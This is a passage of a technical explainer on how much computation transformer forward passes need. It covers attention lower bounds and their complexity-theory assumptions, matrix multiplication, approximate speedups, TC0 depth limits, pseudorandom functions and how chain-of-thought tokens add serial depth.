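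| Earlier tokens | Operations on weights | Operations in attention | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^10 | 16% |
| 100,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^11 | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 95% |

These figures are for one new token. Every token in an input needs its own comparisons, so the arithmetic for attention over the whole input grows with the square of its length.

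The figures are also based on software that uses a standard, exact shortcut. In a model that generates text, a token's activations don't depend on later tokens, so the software can store each token's keys and values and reuse them. Without the stored values, producing the 1,001st token would take about a thousand times as much computation, because the model would have to process all 1,000 earlier tokens again.

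### Irreducibility for one finite network

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition of irreducibility doesn't fit a single network. It requires a program that works for every n, but a network with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, so in principle someone could list the output for each and look up the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table for inputs of 1,000 tokens would need 10^5,000 entries. Nobody could build that table, but the definition doesn't exclude it. The definition also ignores constant factors, yet a method that predicted a network's output with a tenth of the arithmetic would be very useful.

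A more useful version of the question is what fraction of the forward pass's operations the best predictor needs, given a fixed network, range of inputs, acceptable error and maximum predictor size (for instance, no larger than the network itself). Nobody knows how to prove a useful lower limit on this fraction for a particular large trained network.

Theorists have proved results about a related problem, in which the input is the queries, keys and values, and the number of tokens n increases without limit. The results concern how the time to compute attention must grow with n.

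### Does attention have to compare every pair?

The ordinary method of computing attention over n tokens compares about n² pairs. But the input is only 3n vectors and the output is n, so a method that avoided comparing every pair could in principle take time close to n.

Keles and colleagues argue that no such method exists, by showing that it would also solve the orthogonal vectors problem. In this problem, there are two lists of n vectors made of 0s and 1s, each vector of length d. The task is to find out whether some vector a in one list and some vector b in the other have a · b = 0, meaning they never both have a 1 in the same position. When the vectors are moderately long, no known method is much faster than checking all n² pairs.

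The translation into attention takes two steps. A simple way to do the first is to append the complement of each a (0s and 1s swapped) to it, and to replace each b with its complement followed by d 1s. The dot product of the new vectors is d − a · b, which equals d if the original pair was orthogonal and is at most d − 1 otherwise.

The new a vectors now serve as queries, and the new b vectors, multiplied by C = 2 ln n, serve as keys. With every value set to 1 and the division left out, the output for each query is a sum of n exponentials. If no pair is orthogonal, every output is at most n × exp(C(d − 1)). If one pair is orthogonal, its term alone is exp(Cd), which is n² × exp(C(d − 1)) because exp(C) = n². With 1,000 vectors in each list, the largest output is therefore at least a thousand times bigger when an orthogonal pair exists. Checking the n outputs shows whether one exists, even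 if each output is off by 50%.

So an attention algorithm that took n^1.9 steps would also solve orthogonal vectors in about n^1.9 steps. Keles and colleagues extend the argument to ordinary attention, which includes the division, for outputs that are exact or correct to within a fixed percentage.

The scores in this construction are large, and their size affects how quickly attention can be approximated. In *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, Alman and Song (2023) studied vectors whose length is proportional to log n and whose entries are at most B in absolute value. If B grows more slowly than the square root of log n, their algorithm approximates attention very accurately in time close to n. If B is a large enough multiple of the square root of log n, they show that no algorithm can do this in n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε > 0, assuming a hypothesis discussed below.

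Their algorithm replaces the exponential with a polynomial. If all scores are close to zero, exp(q · k) is roughly 1 + q · k. When each value is a single number, the numerator of the attention formula becomes the sum of the v_j plus the dot product of q with the sum of the v_j k_j. Neither sum involves q, so the algorithm can compute both once and reuse them for all n queries. Larger scores need polynomials of higher degree and many more sums, and past the threshold the advantage disappears. The theorem doesn't establish which side of the threshold a given model is on, because it only describes how B grows with n.

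In a real model the length of the vectors doesn't grow with the input. Models usually cut the long vectors into pieces called heads, often of 128 numbers, and run attention separately on each. For any fixed length d, *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm that takes n^(2 − 2/(k+1)) steps, apart from logarithmic factors, where k is d/2 rounded down. That is close to n for vectors of length 2 or 3, n^(4/3) for length 4 or 5, and about n^1.97 for length 128. At a million tokens, n² is only about 1.5 times as large as n^1.97, and the factors left out of the formula would almost certainly cancel the gain. So attention with fixed heads doesn't strictly need to compare every pair, but the algorithm gives no usable saving at the sizes of real models.

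Huang and Chen also mention lower bounds by Josh Alman and Hantao Yu on faster replacements for attention. Alman and Yu show that a transformer can find the most similar pair among many documents, but that under the same kind of hypothesis, no algorithm can do this in much less than quadratic time. A replacement that is always much faster than attention would therefore fail at this task.

### The hypothesis behind these bounds is false

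The lower bounds originally rested on a claim about satisfiability. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing at most k true-or-false variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the n variables makes at least one entry in every clause true. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is the stronger conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

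The link to orthogonal vectors comes from splitting the n variables into two halves, each with 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one position per clause, with a 1 wherever the setting fails to satisfy the clause by itself and a 0 elsewhere. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their vectors are orthogonal. With N = 2^(n/2) vectors per half, an algorithm that finds an orthogonal pair in N^1.9 steps would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out for large k.

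On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic's model independently reached the same result. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that both algorithms count the solutions of a k-SAT formula in 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) steps for any fixed k. The exponent eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n, so ETH is false. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is false too.

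Bounds on attention that depend only on SETH no longer follow from any assumption known to be plausible. They could still be true, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says of ETH's consequences in general in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Supporting them now requires a different basis.

The translation from SAT to orthogonal vectors works in only one direction, so a fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors gives a fast one for SAT, but a fast algorithm for SAT doesn't automatically help with arbitrary lists of vectors. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is therefore a separate claim: for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem for n vectors of length c log n in n^(2−ε) steps. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026), this conjecture is still open, and nobody has found a way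 to use the new SAT algorithms to refute it.

Keles and colleagues prove their bound by a direct reduction from orthogonal vectors, so it also follows from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, without assuming SETH. Alman and Song's proof uses approximate nearest neighbor search instead. But Lijie Chen and Ryan Williams had already shown that if a version of this problem has a much faster than quadratic algorithm, then so does orthogonal vectors, so Alman and Song's bound also follows from that conjecture.

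The conjecture has less support than it did, though, because one of the main reasons to believe it was that SETH implied it. Some related hypotheses could take SETH's place. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new algorithms leave open whether SAT with clauses of unlimited length can be solved with a fixed percentage saving in the exponent. The splitting argument above works for clauses of any length, so if that saving is impossible, orthogonal vectors must also be hard, at least for long vectors. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the hardness of orthogonal vectors from another hypothesis about a special family of formulas. The weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues recommend for most other purposes doesn't help here, because it only rules out SAT algorithms with exponents like n^0.99. A fast orthogonal vectors algorithm would give an exponent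 of 0.95n, which that hypothesis allows.

Other conjectures of this type have failed recently. Chukhin reports that in the same month Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers. Researchers had long conjectured that the problem needs essentially n² steps.

Proofs that need no hypothesis exist only for restricted computers. Chukhin proves that circuits of AND and OR gates with any fixed depth need at least n^(2−ε) gates to solve orthogonal vectors when the vectors are somewhat longer than log n. Such circuits can't add up a long list of bits, so the result doesn't rule out faster programs on ordinary computers. For general circuits, the proven bounds are much weaker. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first proof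 that a natural problem of this type needs circuits of more than linear size. The problem is to check whether all items in a list are different, and the bound is n times a power of log n, which is far below an unconditional quadratic bound for attention.

### Why the refutation doesn't speed anything up

The new SAT algorithms have no practical effect on neural networks or on SAT itself. In an October 2026 note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the version of its algorithm that achieves the stated running time simply tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store a formula large enough to benefit.

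The saving appears slowly under the running-time formula. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be about 0.97n for a million variables and slightly more than n for a thousand, compared with n for exhaustive search. A simpler algorithm might start saving work earlier, and the mathematician John D. Cook (2026) noted in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation appeared within a month. But a hypothesis about what happens as n grows forever can fail without any change at the sizes people use. Similarly, lower bounds on attention would hold in the limit even if a clever method saved 90% of the work on every input that a model can accept.

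### Matrix multiplication and large batches

For short inputs, attention is a small part of the work, and most operations are multiplications by weights. These may have an exact shortcut when the model processes many tokens at once, because the tokens' activations then form a matrix and each multiplication by weights becomes a product of two matrices. If the batch has 8,192 tokens and the weight matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, the ordinary method takes about 2 × 8,192³ operations, or 1.1 × 10¹².

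In the late 1960s, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices with fewer operations. When each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method multiplies eight pairs of blocks, while Strassen's multiplies only seven but needs some extra additions. One round of this saves up to an eighth of the work, and repeating it inside the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations for n-by-n matrices.

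The best possible exponent is 9/4. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a method that achieves it, and on November 24 it published a proof that no method has a lower exponent. Aaronson (2026) wrote in a November 25 blog post that the lower bound surprised him even more than the answer, because he had never expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

For a batch as large as the layer is wide, an exponent of 9/4 means that each token's share of the work grows as n^1.25 instead of n². If the hidden constants were equal, which is very unlikely, the saving at n = 8,192 would be a factor of about 860. Earlier methods with record exponents were slower than the ordinary one for any matrix that fits in a computer, and we can't tell from the exponent alone whether the new method is better. The lower bound means that, as matrices grow, no method for arbitrary matrices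 can get each token's share down to about n, the time it takes just to read and write the token's activations.

None of this sets a minimum on the number of operations a network needs to process one token. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a single vector takes about 2n² operations by the ordinary method, which for large n is already less than n^2.25. The theorem also treats both matrices as unknown until the computation starts. A trained network's weights are fixed, so a developer can look for structure in them beforehand. For example, some 8,192-by-8,192 matrices are the product of an 8,192-by-1,024 matrix and a 1,024-by-8,192 one. Multiplying by the two smaller matrices in turn takes a quarter of the operations and gives exactly the same result.

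Most matrices have no structure that saves this much as n grows. A counting argument shows this for matrices of 0s and 1s with arithmetic modulo 2. There are 2^(n²) such matrices, and each needs a different program. Programs with few operations have short descriptions, so there are too few of them to cover most matrices. As a result, most matrices need at least about n²/(4 log₂ n) operations, which is n²/52 for n = 8,192. But training doesn't pick matrices at random, so the argument doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular trained matrix.

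### Approximate savings

Trained weight matrices are rarely exact products of thinner ones, and most practical methods for skipping arithmetic change the output slightly. Three of these methods are easy to compare using the 70-billion-weight model.

Early exit stops the forward pass partway through when the prediction for the next token seems unlikely to change. Each layer adds a correction to a running list of activations, so one can feed the list into the final output step after any layer. Stopping after 40 of 80 layers cuts the work for that token by about half. If half the tokens stop there and the rest go through every layer, the total work falls by about a quarter. Cutting the work tenfold would require the average token to stop after eight layers.

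Checking whether to stop also takes computation. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the output step multiplies by a matrix of about a billion weights, which is more than a typical layer of this model contains. Running it after every layer would more than double the computation for a token that never stops early, so a practical system has to check at only a few layers or use a much smaller test. Processing later tokens also requires this token's keys and values from the layers it skipped, so the system has to compute or approximate them.

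Layer skipping leaves out the same layers for every token, or uses a small test to choose which ones to leave out. The running list of activations makes this possible too, because the next layer can work with a list that lacks one correction. Leaving out 20 of the 80 layers saves a quarter of the work, minus any work spent on the test. But some inputs may depend on a correction that seemed unimportant on the inputs used to choose the layers. No theorem gives the resulting loss of accuracy, which can be small on easy questions and larger on hard ones, so developers have to measure it for each model and each kind of task.

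Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Keles and colleagues list several designs, including Longformer and Big Bird, which restrict the pattern of comparisons, and Reformer, which uses hashing to find keys that are likely to match a query. If a model compares each new token with at most 2,048 earlier ones, then after 100,000 tokens, attention takes about 5 × 10^9 operations per new token instead of 2.6 × 10^11. This cuts the total operations for that token by nearly two thirds, not counting the work of choosing the 2,048. After only 1,000 tokens, it saves nothing because the model still compares the new token with all the earlier ones.

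Choosing the right tokens is the difficult part. In Keles and colleagues' construction, the whole answer can depend on one key whose score is slightly higher than the others, so a method that misses that key gets the answer wrong. Huang and Chen show that finding the highest-scoring key for every query is no harder than computing attention, but for vectors of fixed length the best known methods for both take about the same time. Unless someone finds a better algorithm for finding those keys, a much faster sparse method must therefore miss the right keys on some inputs. Such inputs may be rare in ordinary text, but the theorems don't establish how often they occur.

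Methods that guarantee their accuracy can also need much more computation as the allowed error shrinks. Alman and Song cite an algorithm by Zandieh and colleagues that approximates attention in about n^1.17 × d/ε² steps, where ε is the relative error. For 100,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, this is about 140 times faster than comparing all pairs if an error of 10% is allowed. Reducing the error to 1% multiplies the work by 100, which leaves the algorithm only about 1.4 times faster.

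## What the fixed depth of a transformer does and does not imply

A forward pass over a million tokens takes far more arithmetic than one over a thousand, but it goes through the same number of layers. Theorists have used this fact to show that, in one forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only functions in TC0. This limit doesn't imply that such a network is easy to predict.

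### From layers to circuits

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved the limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* by translating a transformer into a circuit one layer at a time. They assume that for an input of n tokens, each vector inside the network has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. Such a vector has at most 2^(c log n) = n^c possible values, so a circuit can compute any function of it with a lookup table. The table has one AND gate for each possible value, which outputs 1 only for that value, and one OR gate for each bit of the result, connected to the AND gates of the values for which that bit should be 1. Including the NOT gates on the inputs, the table has depth 3 and about n^c gates, whatever the function is.

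The circuit for one layer has five stages, which it carries out for all tokens at the same time:

1. A table computes the attention score for each pair of tokens from their two vectors.
2. An adding circuit sums each token's n scores.
3. A table multiplies each vector by its score's share of that sum.
4. An adding circuit sums the n results.
5. A table combines the outputs of the attention heads with the token's previous vector, which covers the rest of the layer.

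Circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can't add n numbers in a fixed depth with polynomially many gates, but circuits with majority gates can. If the addition takes depth s, a transformer layer takes depth 9 + 2s, and a transformer with d layers takes depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. The extra 3 is for a table that encodes the input tokens. This depth doesn't depend on n, so a longer input, which needs more and larger tables, makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

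The limit on precision keeps the tables small. If vectors could have n bits, a table would need 2^n gates. Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation assumed unlimited precision, which lets a single number hold an entire memory. At the other extreme, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that transformers with a constant number of bits can compute only functions in AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. Such a network can't spread its attention evenly over a very long input, because a share of 1/n eventually rounds to zero. If precision grows like log n and the vectors may also get longer with the input, transformers can compute everything in TC0, so the TC0 bound is essentially tight.

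The circuit in the proof does not reduce the computation needed to run a network. In the 70-billion-weight model from the previous section, a vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has 131,072 bits, so one table would need about 2^131,072 gates. Ordinary arithmetic circuits could replace the tables, but they would do the same computation as the network.

The theorem implies that, unless TC0 = P, no fixed-depth transformer can solve a P-complete problem, such as predicting Rule 110, in one forward pass for inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving linear equations as P-complete, but this is only true if the solution has to be nonnegative; ordinary linear systems are in NC. They note that these limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs and mostly concern exact solutions. The theorem doesn't cover a network that reads its own earlier output, because doing so adds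 serial steps.

### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone reads out a long list of moves that each rearrange the row. The task is to find the final order of the cups. Counting how often each move occurs isn't enough, because the result also depends on the sequence of the moves. Swapping the first two cups and then shifting every cup one place to the right, with the last going to the front, turns ABCDE into EBACD. Shifting first and then swapping gives AEBCD.

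The obvious method takes one step per move, but a much shallower method combines neighboring moves in pairs, since any two make a single rearrangement. Many processors can do this in parallel, as they can when adding a list of numbers, and reduce 1,024 moves to one in ten rounds. This puts the problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. NC1 contains TC0 and is part of NC.

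A method with a fixed number of rounds would be very surprising, because David Barrington showed in 1986 how to rewrite any NC1 circuit as a list of moves for five cups. The key step is the AND gate. Let P be the move that sends the cup in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Let Q send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. For two true-or-false values x and y, the list is:

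- P if x is true
- Q if y is true
- P in reverse if x is true
- Q in reverse if y is true

If x or y is false, the remaining moves cancel and the row doesn't change. If both are true, the cups move from place 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1. So the row changes exactly when "x and y" is true.

The combined move is also a cycle through all five places, so after relabeling the places it can serve as P or Q in another AND gate. A NOT gate needs one extra fixed move. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth k log n becomes a list of roughly n^(2k) moves, which is still polynomial. This doesn't work with four cups or fewer, because repeatedly combining moves this way eventually leaves every cup where it started.

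If a TC0 circuit could find the final order of the cups, it could evaluate every NC1 circuit. The cup problem is outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 are different, and most theorists believe they are.

### Step-by-step machines that a shallow network can jump ahead of

The row of cups is an example of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how deep a transformer must be to compute the automaton's state after every symbol. They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of symbols. A shortcut reduces the depth needed, but the network still processes every symbol, usually with far more arithmetic than the automaton's one table lookup per symbol.

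| Automaton | Depth of the transformer |
|---|---|
| Any finite automaton | Proportional to log T is enough |
| Any "solvable" automaton | A fixed depth that depends on the number of states |
| A walker in a corridor with a wall at each end | 2 layers, with one nonstandard operation |
| Five cups, or any other automaton that isn't solvable | No fixed depth is enough, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The simplest solvable automaton tracks parity, or whether it has read an odd or even number of 1s. One transformer layer can do this by using attention to count the 1s and the rest of the layer to work out whether the count is odd. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that every solvable automaton can be broken down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. One layer can simulate either kind of component. However, the theorem doesn't provide an easy way to find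 the components, and the width in Liu and colleagues' general construction grows doubly exponentially with the number of states.

They then trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. The networks saw at most a million sequences, far too few to memorize the task. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences. This included the five cups, which fits the theory, since log₂ 100 is less than 7. Training was unstable, and some networks got worse as it continued. In a network trained on the corridor, they found attention heads that located the walker's last contact with each wall, as in their own construction. They don't claim that trained networks generally work like their constructions.

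The learned shortcuts failed on unusual inputs. In training, each symbol of the parity task was a 1 with probability one half. Accuracy dropped when Liu and colleagues changed that probability, and it was lowest on sequences with rare numbers of 1s. They attribute this to the network counting the 1s but learning whether a count is odd only for counts it has seen. The chance that a random sequence of 100 symbols has 80 or more 1s is less than one in a billion, so a network trained on a million sequences has almost certainly never seen such a count. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Recurrent networks, which update a state one symbol at a time, made no errors on either test, and neither did transformers trained to write out the intermediate states.

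Parity is in TC0, so these failures come from training and not from a lack of depth. They weaken a suggestion in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that researchers could test whether a problem is in TC0 by training a transformer on it. Success on harder instances than the network was trained on is some evidence that the problem is in TC0, but failure is very little evidence that it isn't. The parity result is more encouraging for prediction, because someone who knew that the network counted could have predicted where it would fail. If they had known only what it was trained to do, they would have wrongly expected it to be right on a sequence with 80 ones.

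### When depth grows with the logarithm of the input

Real transformers are deep compared with the logarithm of their input length, n. For a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, and large models often have 80 layers or more. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) therefore asked what a transformer can do if its depth can grow in proportion to log n.

They proved that logarithmic depth is enough to simulate any finite automaton. A single network can do it for inputs of any length n by repeating the same block of eight layers about log₂ n times. If each length can have its own network, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. Logarithmic depth is also enough for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from one point to another. The method finds all pairs of points at most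 one link apart, then at most two, then at most four, and so on. For n points, it takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers.

One can also use these formulas to find out how large an input a network of a given depth can handle:

| Layers | Symbols read by an automaton | Points in a graph | Extra tokens for the graph method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 | 128 | 2.1 million |
| 80 | 262,144 | 2.1 billion | 10^28 |

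The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 symbols, apparently because it leaves out the rounding. It also calls the limits for 80 layers practically unbounded, but this is misleading for graphs because the method needs n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n points, one for every possible combination of start, midpoint and end of a path. Eighty layers would be deep enough to solve the problem for two billion points, but the amount of work would be prohibitive.

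Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks on even permutations of five objects, which are as hard to compose as all the permutations. For each network, they found the last position in a sequence at which it was still at least 95% accurate. With a fixed width of 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the best networks followed the line

```
layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8
```

so doubling the length took about five more layers. The line gives a length of about 23 for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Extra width helped much less. At 6 layers, doubling the width added only about seven symbols. This agrees with the theory, since a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 if its width grows only polynomially. It doesn't show that the networks learned the method from the proof.

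Unless NC = P, a transformer whose depth grows logarithmically with the input length n, or even as a fixed power of log n, still can't solve P-complete problems for inputs of every length.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

| Statement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transformers with fixed depth and logarithmic precision compute only functions in TC0 | Proved |
| Composing permutations of five objects is in TC0 only if TC0 = NC1 | Proved |
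| TC0 ≠ NC1 | Widely believed, open |
| NC ≠ P | Widely believed, open |
| VP ≠ VNP | Proved in November 2026, settles neither of the two open questions |

In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed even TC0 = P as an open question. A proof of TC0 ≠ NC1 or NC ≠ P would have answered it, because either implies TC0 ≠ P.

Existing lower bounds are far from separating TC0 from NC1. *TC0 wires*, an August 2026 entry in an online list of open problems, describes one of the best, which shows that any threshold circuit of depth d that computes the parity of n inputs needs about n^(1 + 2.41^−d) wires. At depth 10 the exponent is about 1.00015, so for a million inputs the bound is only about 0.2% above n. Yet Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed that TC0 ≠ NC1 would follow from a bound of this form for one of the hardest problems in NC1, if it held with constants arbitrarily close to 1 in place of 2.41.

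Lower bounds are hard to prove even for threshold circuits of depth 2. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) proved that a function from a class theorists believe to be far larger than P needs nearly n^2.5 gates at that depth, the first improvement in about a decade. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) that nobody can even prove that nonuniform TC0 doesn't contain NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. "Nonuniform" means that the circuits for different input lengths don't have to be generated by a single algorithm. Fortnow thinks nonuniformity suits neural networks, because developers compute the weights in advance and replace them when they build a larger model.

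In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI proved that L = RL = BPL (discussed in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean*, 2026), which means that random choices don't let a computer with very little memory solve more problems. These classes lie between NC1 and P, but proving them equal doesn't show that any other classes differ.

The other result is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on November 23. It concerns algebraic circuits, which start from variables and constants and can only add and multiply. VP contains the families of polynomials that small algebraic circuits can compute, including the determinant of a matrix. The permanent, which has the determinant's formula without the minus signs, is in VNP. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs circuits of size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some c > 0, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.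 Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Logic circuits can work with the individual bits of a number, unlike algebraic circuits, so they could be much more powerful. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the theorem therefore doesn't imply the corresponding statement about logic circuits. Even that statement would mean only that problems at least as hard as those in NP have no small circuits of depth (log n)², not that any problem in P is outside NC.

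### Why a shallow network can still be unpredictable

Even if TC0 is as limited as theorists believe, its limits concern the number of successive steps. The total work can still be any polynomial in the input size, and n³ or n^10 operations can be far too many. A problem can also be solvable in very few successive steps and have no known shortcut. For orthogonal vectors, the problem behind the lower bounds on attention, a circuit can test every pair at once and then check whether any test succeeded, but no known algorithm does much less total work.

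Cryptography provides a stronger example. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and nobody without the key can efficiently distinguish its outputs from random ones, even after choosing many inputs and seeing the results. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold designed a candidate that is in TC0. Its key includes secret numbers a₀, a₁, ..., aₙ, and it also uses a number g whose powers modulo a prime p repeat every q steps. Given n bits, the function multiplies a₀ by aᵢ for every bit i that is 1, reduces the product modulo q, and outputs g raised to that power, modulo p.

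As a toy example, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, a₀ = 3, and a₁, a₂, a₃ = 4, 7, 5. The input 101 gives 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, which is 5 modulo 11, so the output is 2^5 = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. The input 111 gives 3 × 4 × 7 × 5 = 420, which is 2 modulo 11, so the output is 2^2 = 4. Anyone could work out the key from a few outputs when the numbers are this small, but no known method for ordinary computers can do so in a reasonable time when the primes are several thousand bits long.

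Threshold circuits can multiply a whole list of numbers in a fixed depth, so this doesn't require a long chain of multiplications. They can also compute the power of g this way, by multiplying a selection of g, g², g⁴, g⁸ and so on, which the designer computes in advance. The function is only a candidate because its security depends on an unproved assumption about powers modulo p. A large quantum computer would break the function.

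If the assumption holds, a network of fixed depth could compute this function, and a record of a billion outputs would be no practical help in predicting the next one. Using much more computation than the network does wouldn't help either, unless it was enough to break the cryptography. But this only affects observers who lack the key. A developer has the weights, which contain the key, and can get any output from one forward pass.

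Averages can be easier to predict than individual outputs. In a version of the function with a single output bit, about half of all inputs must give a 1, since otherwise an observer could distinguish the function from coin flips by counting. But averages aren't always easy to calculate from a circuit's description. The lower bound by Chen and colleagues relies on a new method for estimating, without random sampling, how often a certain kind of shallow threshold circuit outputs 1, and this method is only slightly faster than trying all 2^n inputs. Running the circuit on 2,500 random inputs typically gives that frequency to within about one percentage point.

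Pseudorandom functions also help explain why researchers have proved so little about TC0. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that the usual kind of lower-bound proof contains an efficient test that distinguishes functions with small circuits from random ones. Such a test for TC0 would break Naor and Reingold's function. If that function is secure, no proof of this kind can show that a problem needs more than polynomially many gates in TC0.

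### Is training likely to produce such a network?

Training on examples can't teach a network to imitate a secure pseudorandom function whose key is unknown. If it could, the network would predict outputs it had never seen, and anyone could use it to distinguish the function from a random one. So if Naor and Reingold's function is secure, some TC0 circuits can't be found or well approximated from examples alone. This is a counterexample, for algorithms that learn only from examples, to a commenter's suggestion on Fortnow's 2025 post that whenever a problem has a TC0 circuit, some algorithm can find it or a good approximation.

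Training could in principle produce a different pseudorandom function that nobody designed, but there is little reason to expect this. Training improves predictions of text or scores on tasks, and an output that looks random to everyone without a key rarely helps with either. Naor and Reingold's function also needs exact arithmetic on very large numbers, where one wrong digit ruins the result. Liu and colleagues' networks had trouble learning a function as simple as parity in a way that worked for every count of 1s. Their experiments used small networks and simple tasks, so they are only weak evidence about large models.

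Someone with access to a network's weights could instead give it such a function by setting some of them by hand. A prompt could also supply the function, since Merrill and Sabharwal constructed transformers that can evaluate any TC0 circuit of a given depth when the input includes its description. And a model can learn a published encryption method from texts that explain it, which the argument about learning from examples doesn't rule out. In the last two cases, the key might be in the prompt, where an observer with access to the prompt would find it.

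Predicting the result of a forward pass can take a lot of computation even if the pass contains no hidden secret. People can easily tell a language model's text from random tokens, but that doesn't give them a way to find the model's next token with less work than a forward pass.

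## Long generations

A language model that writes 10,000 tokens runs 10,000 forward passes, and each pass needs the token the previous pass produced. The fixed number of layers therefore limits what the model can compute before producing its next token, but not what it can compute over a whole text.

### How writing a token adds depth

Within one pass, information moves only upward through the layers. Layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed for this token and earlier ones, but nothing from layer 80 can return to layer 1. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states that information travels at most as many steps as there are layers. Choosing a token gets around this limit, because the model turns the last layer's result into a token and feeds it into the first layer of the next pass. With 80 layers and 10,000 tokens, the longest chain of dependent steps can be 800,000 layers long.

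Each forward pass outputs one token, which carries at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, while the activations that produced it contain many thousands of numbers. Later passes can also read the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, but each layer can use only what the layers below it computed. The token is therefore the only way for information from the top layer to reach the bottom layers of the next pass.

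In the five-cup problem from the previous section, the model can write down the order of the cups after every move. Each pass then only has to combine one order with one move, which a small table can do. A list of 1,024 moves requires 1,024 written orders, but the number of layers doesn't depend on the list's length.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to any logic circuit. For each gate, the model writes one token, which is the gate's output, 0 or 1. Each position in the text has a fixed code that specifies the type of the next gate and where its two inputs are. Attention fetches the two values, and the rest of the network combines them. Suppose the circuit computes "not x, and y", with x = 0 and y = 1. The model writes 1 for "not x", looks back at that 1 and at y, and writes 1 for the result. A circuit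 with T gates takes T tokens, however deep it is, because each value the model writes becomes an input that it can read directly when computing later gates.

The content of the tokens matters. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots added passes but carried no intermediate results from one to the next.

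Checking a text takes much less depth than writing it. Given all 10,000 tokens, the model can process them in one pass and compare each with the one it would have chosen. Speculative decoding uses this to speed up generation. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the guesses up to the first mistake. If each guess has an independent 80% chance of being right and the small model guesses four tokens ahead, the large model produces an average of about 3.4 tokens per pass, including one that it supplies itself. This shortcut is exact, but it reduces only depth and not total work, because the large model still processes every token and the work on wrong guesses is wasted.

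### What more steps add

The number of written steps determines how much a transformer gains. In the table, n is the length of the input.

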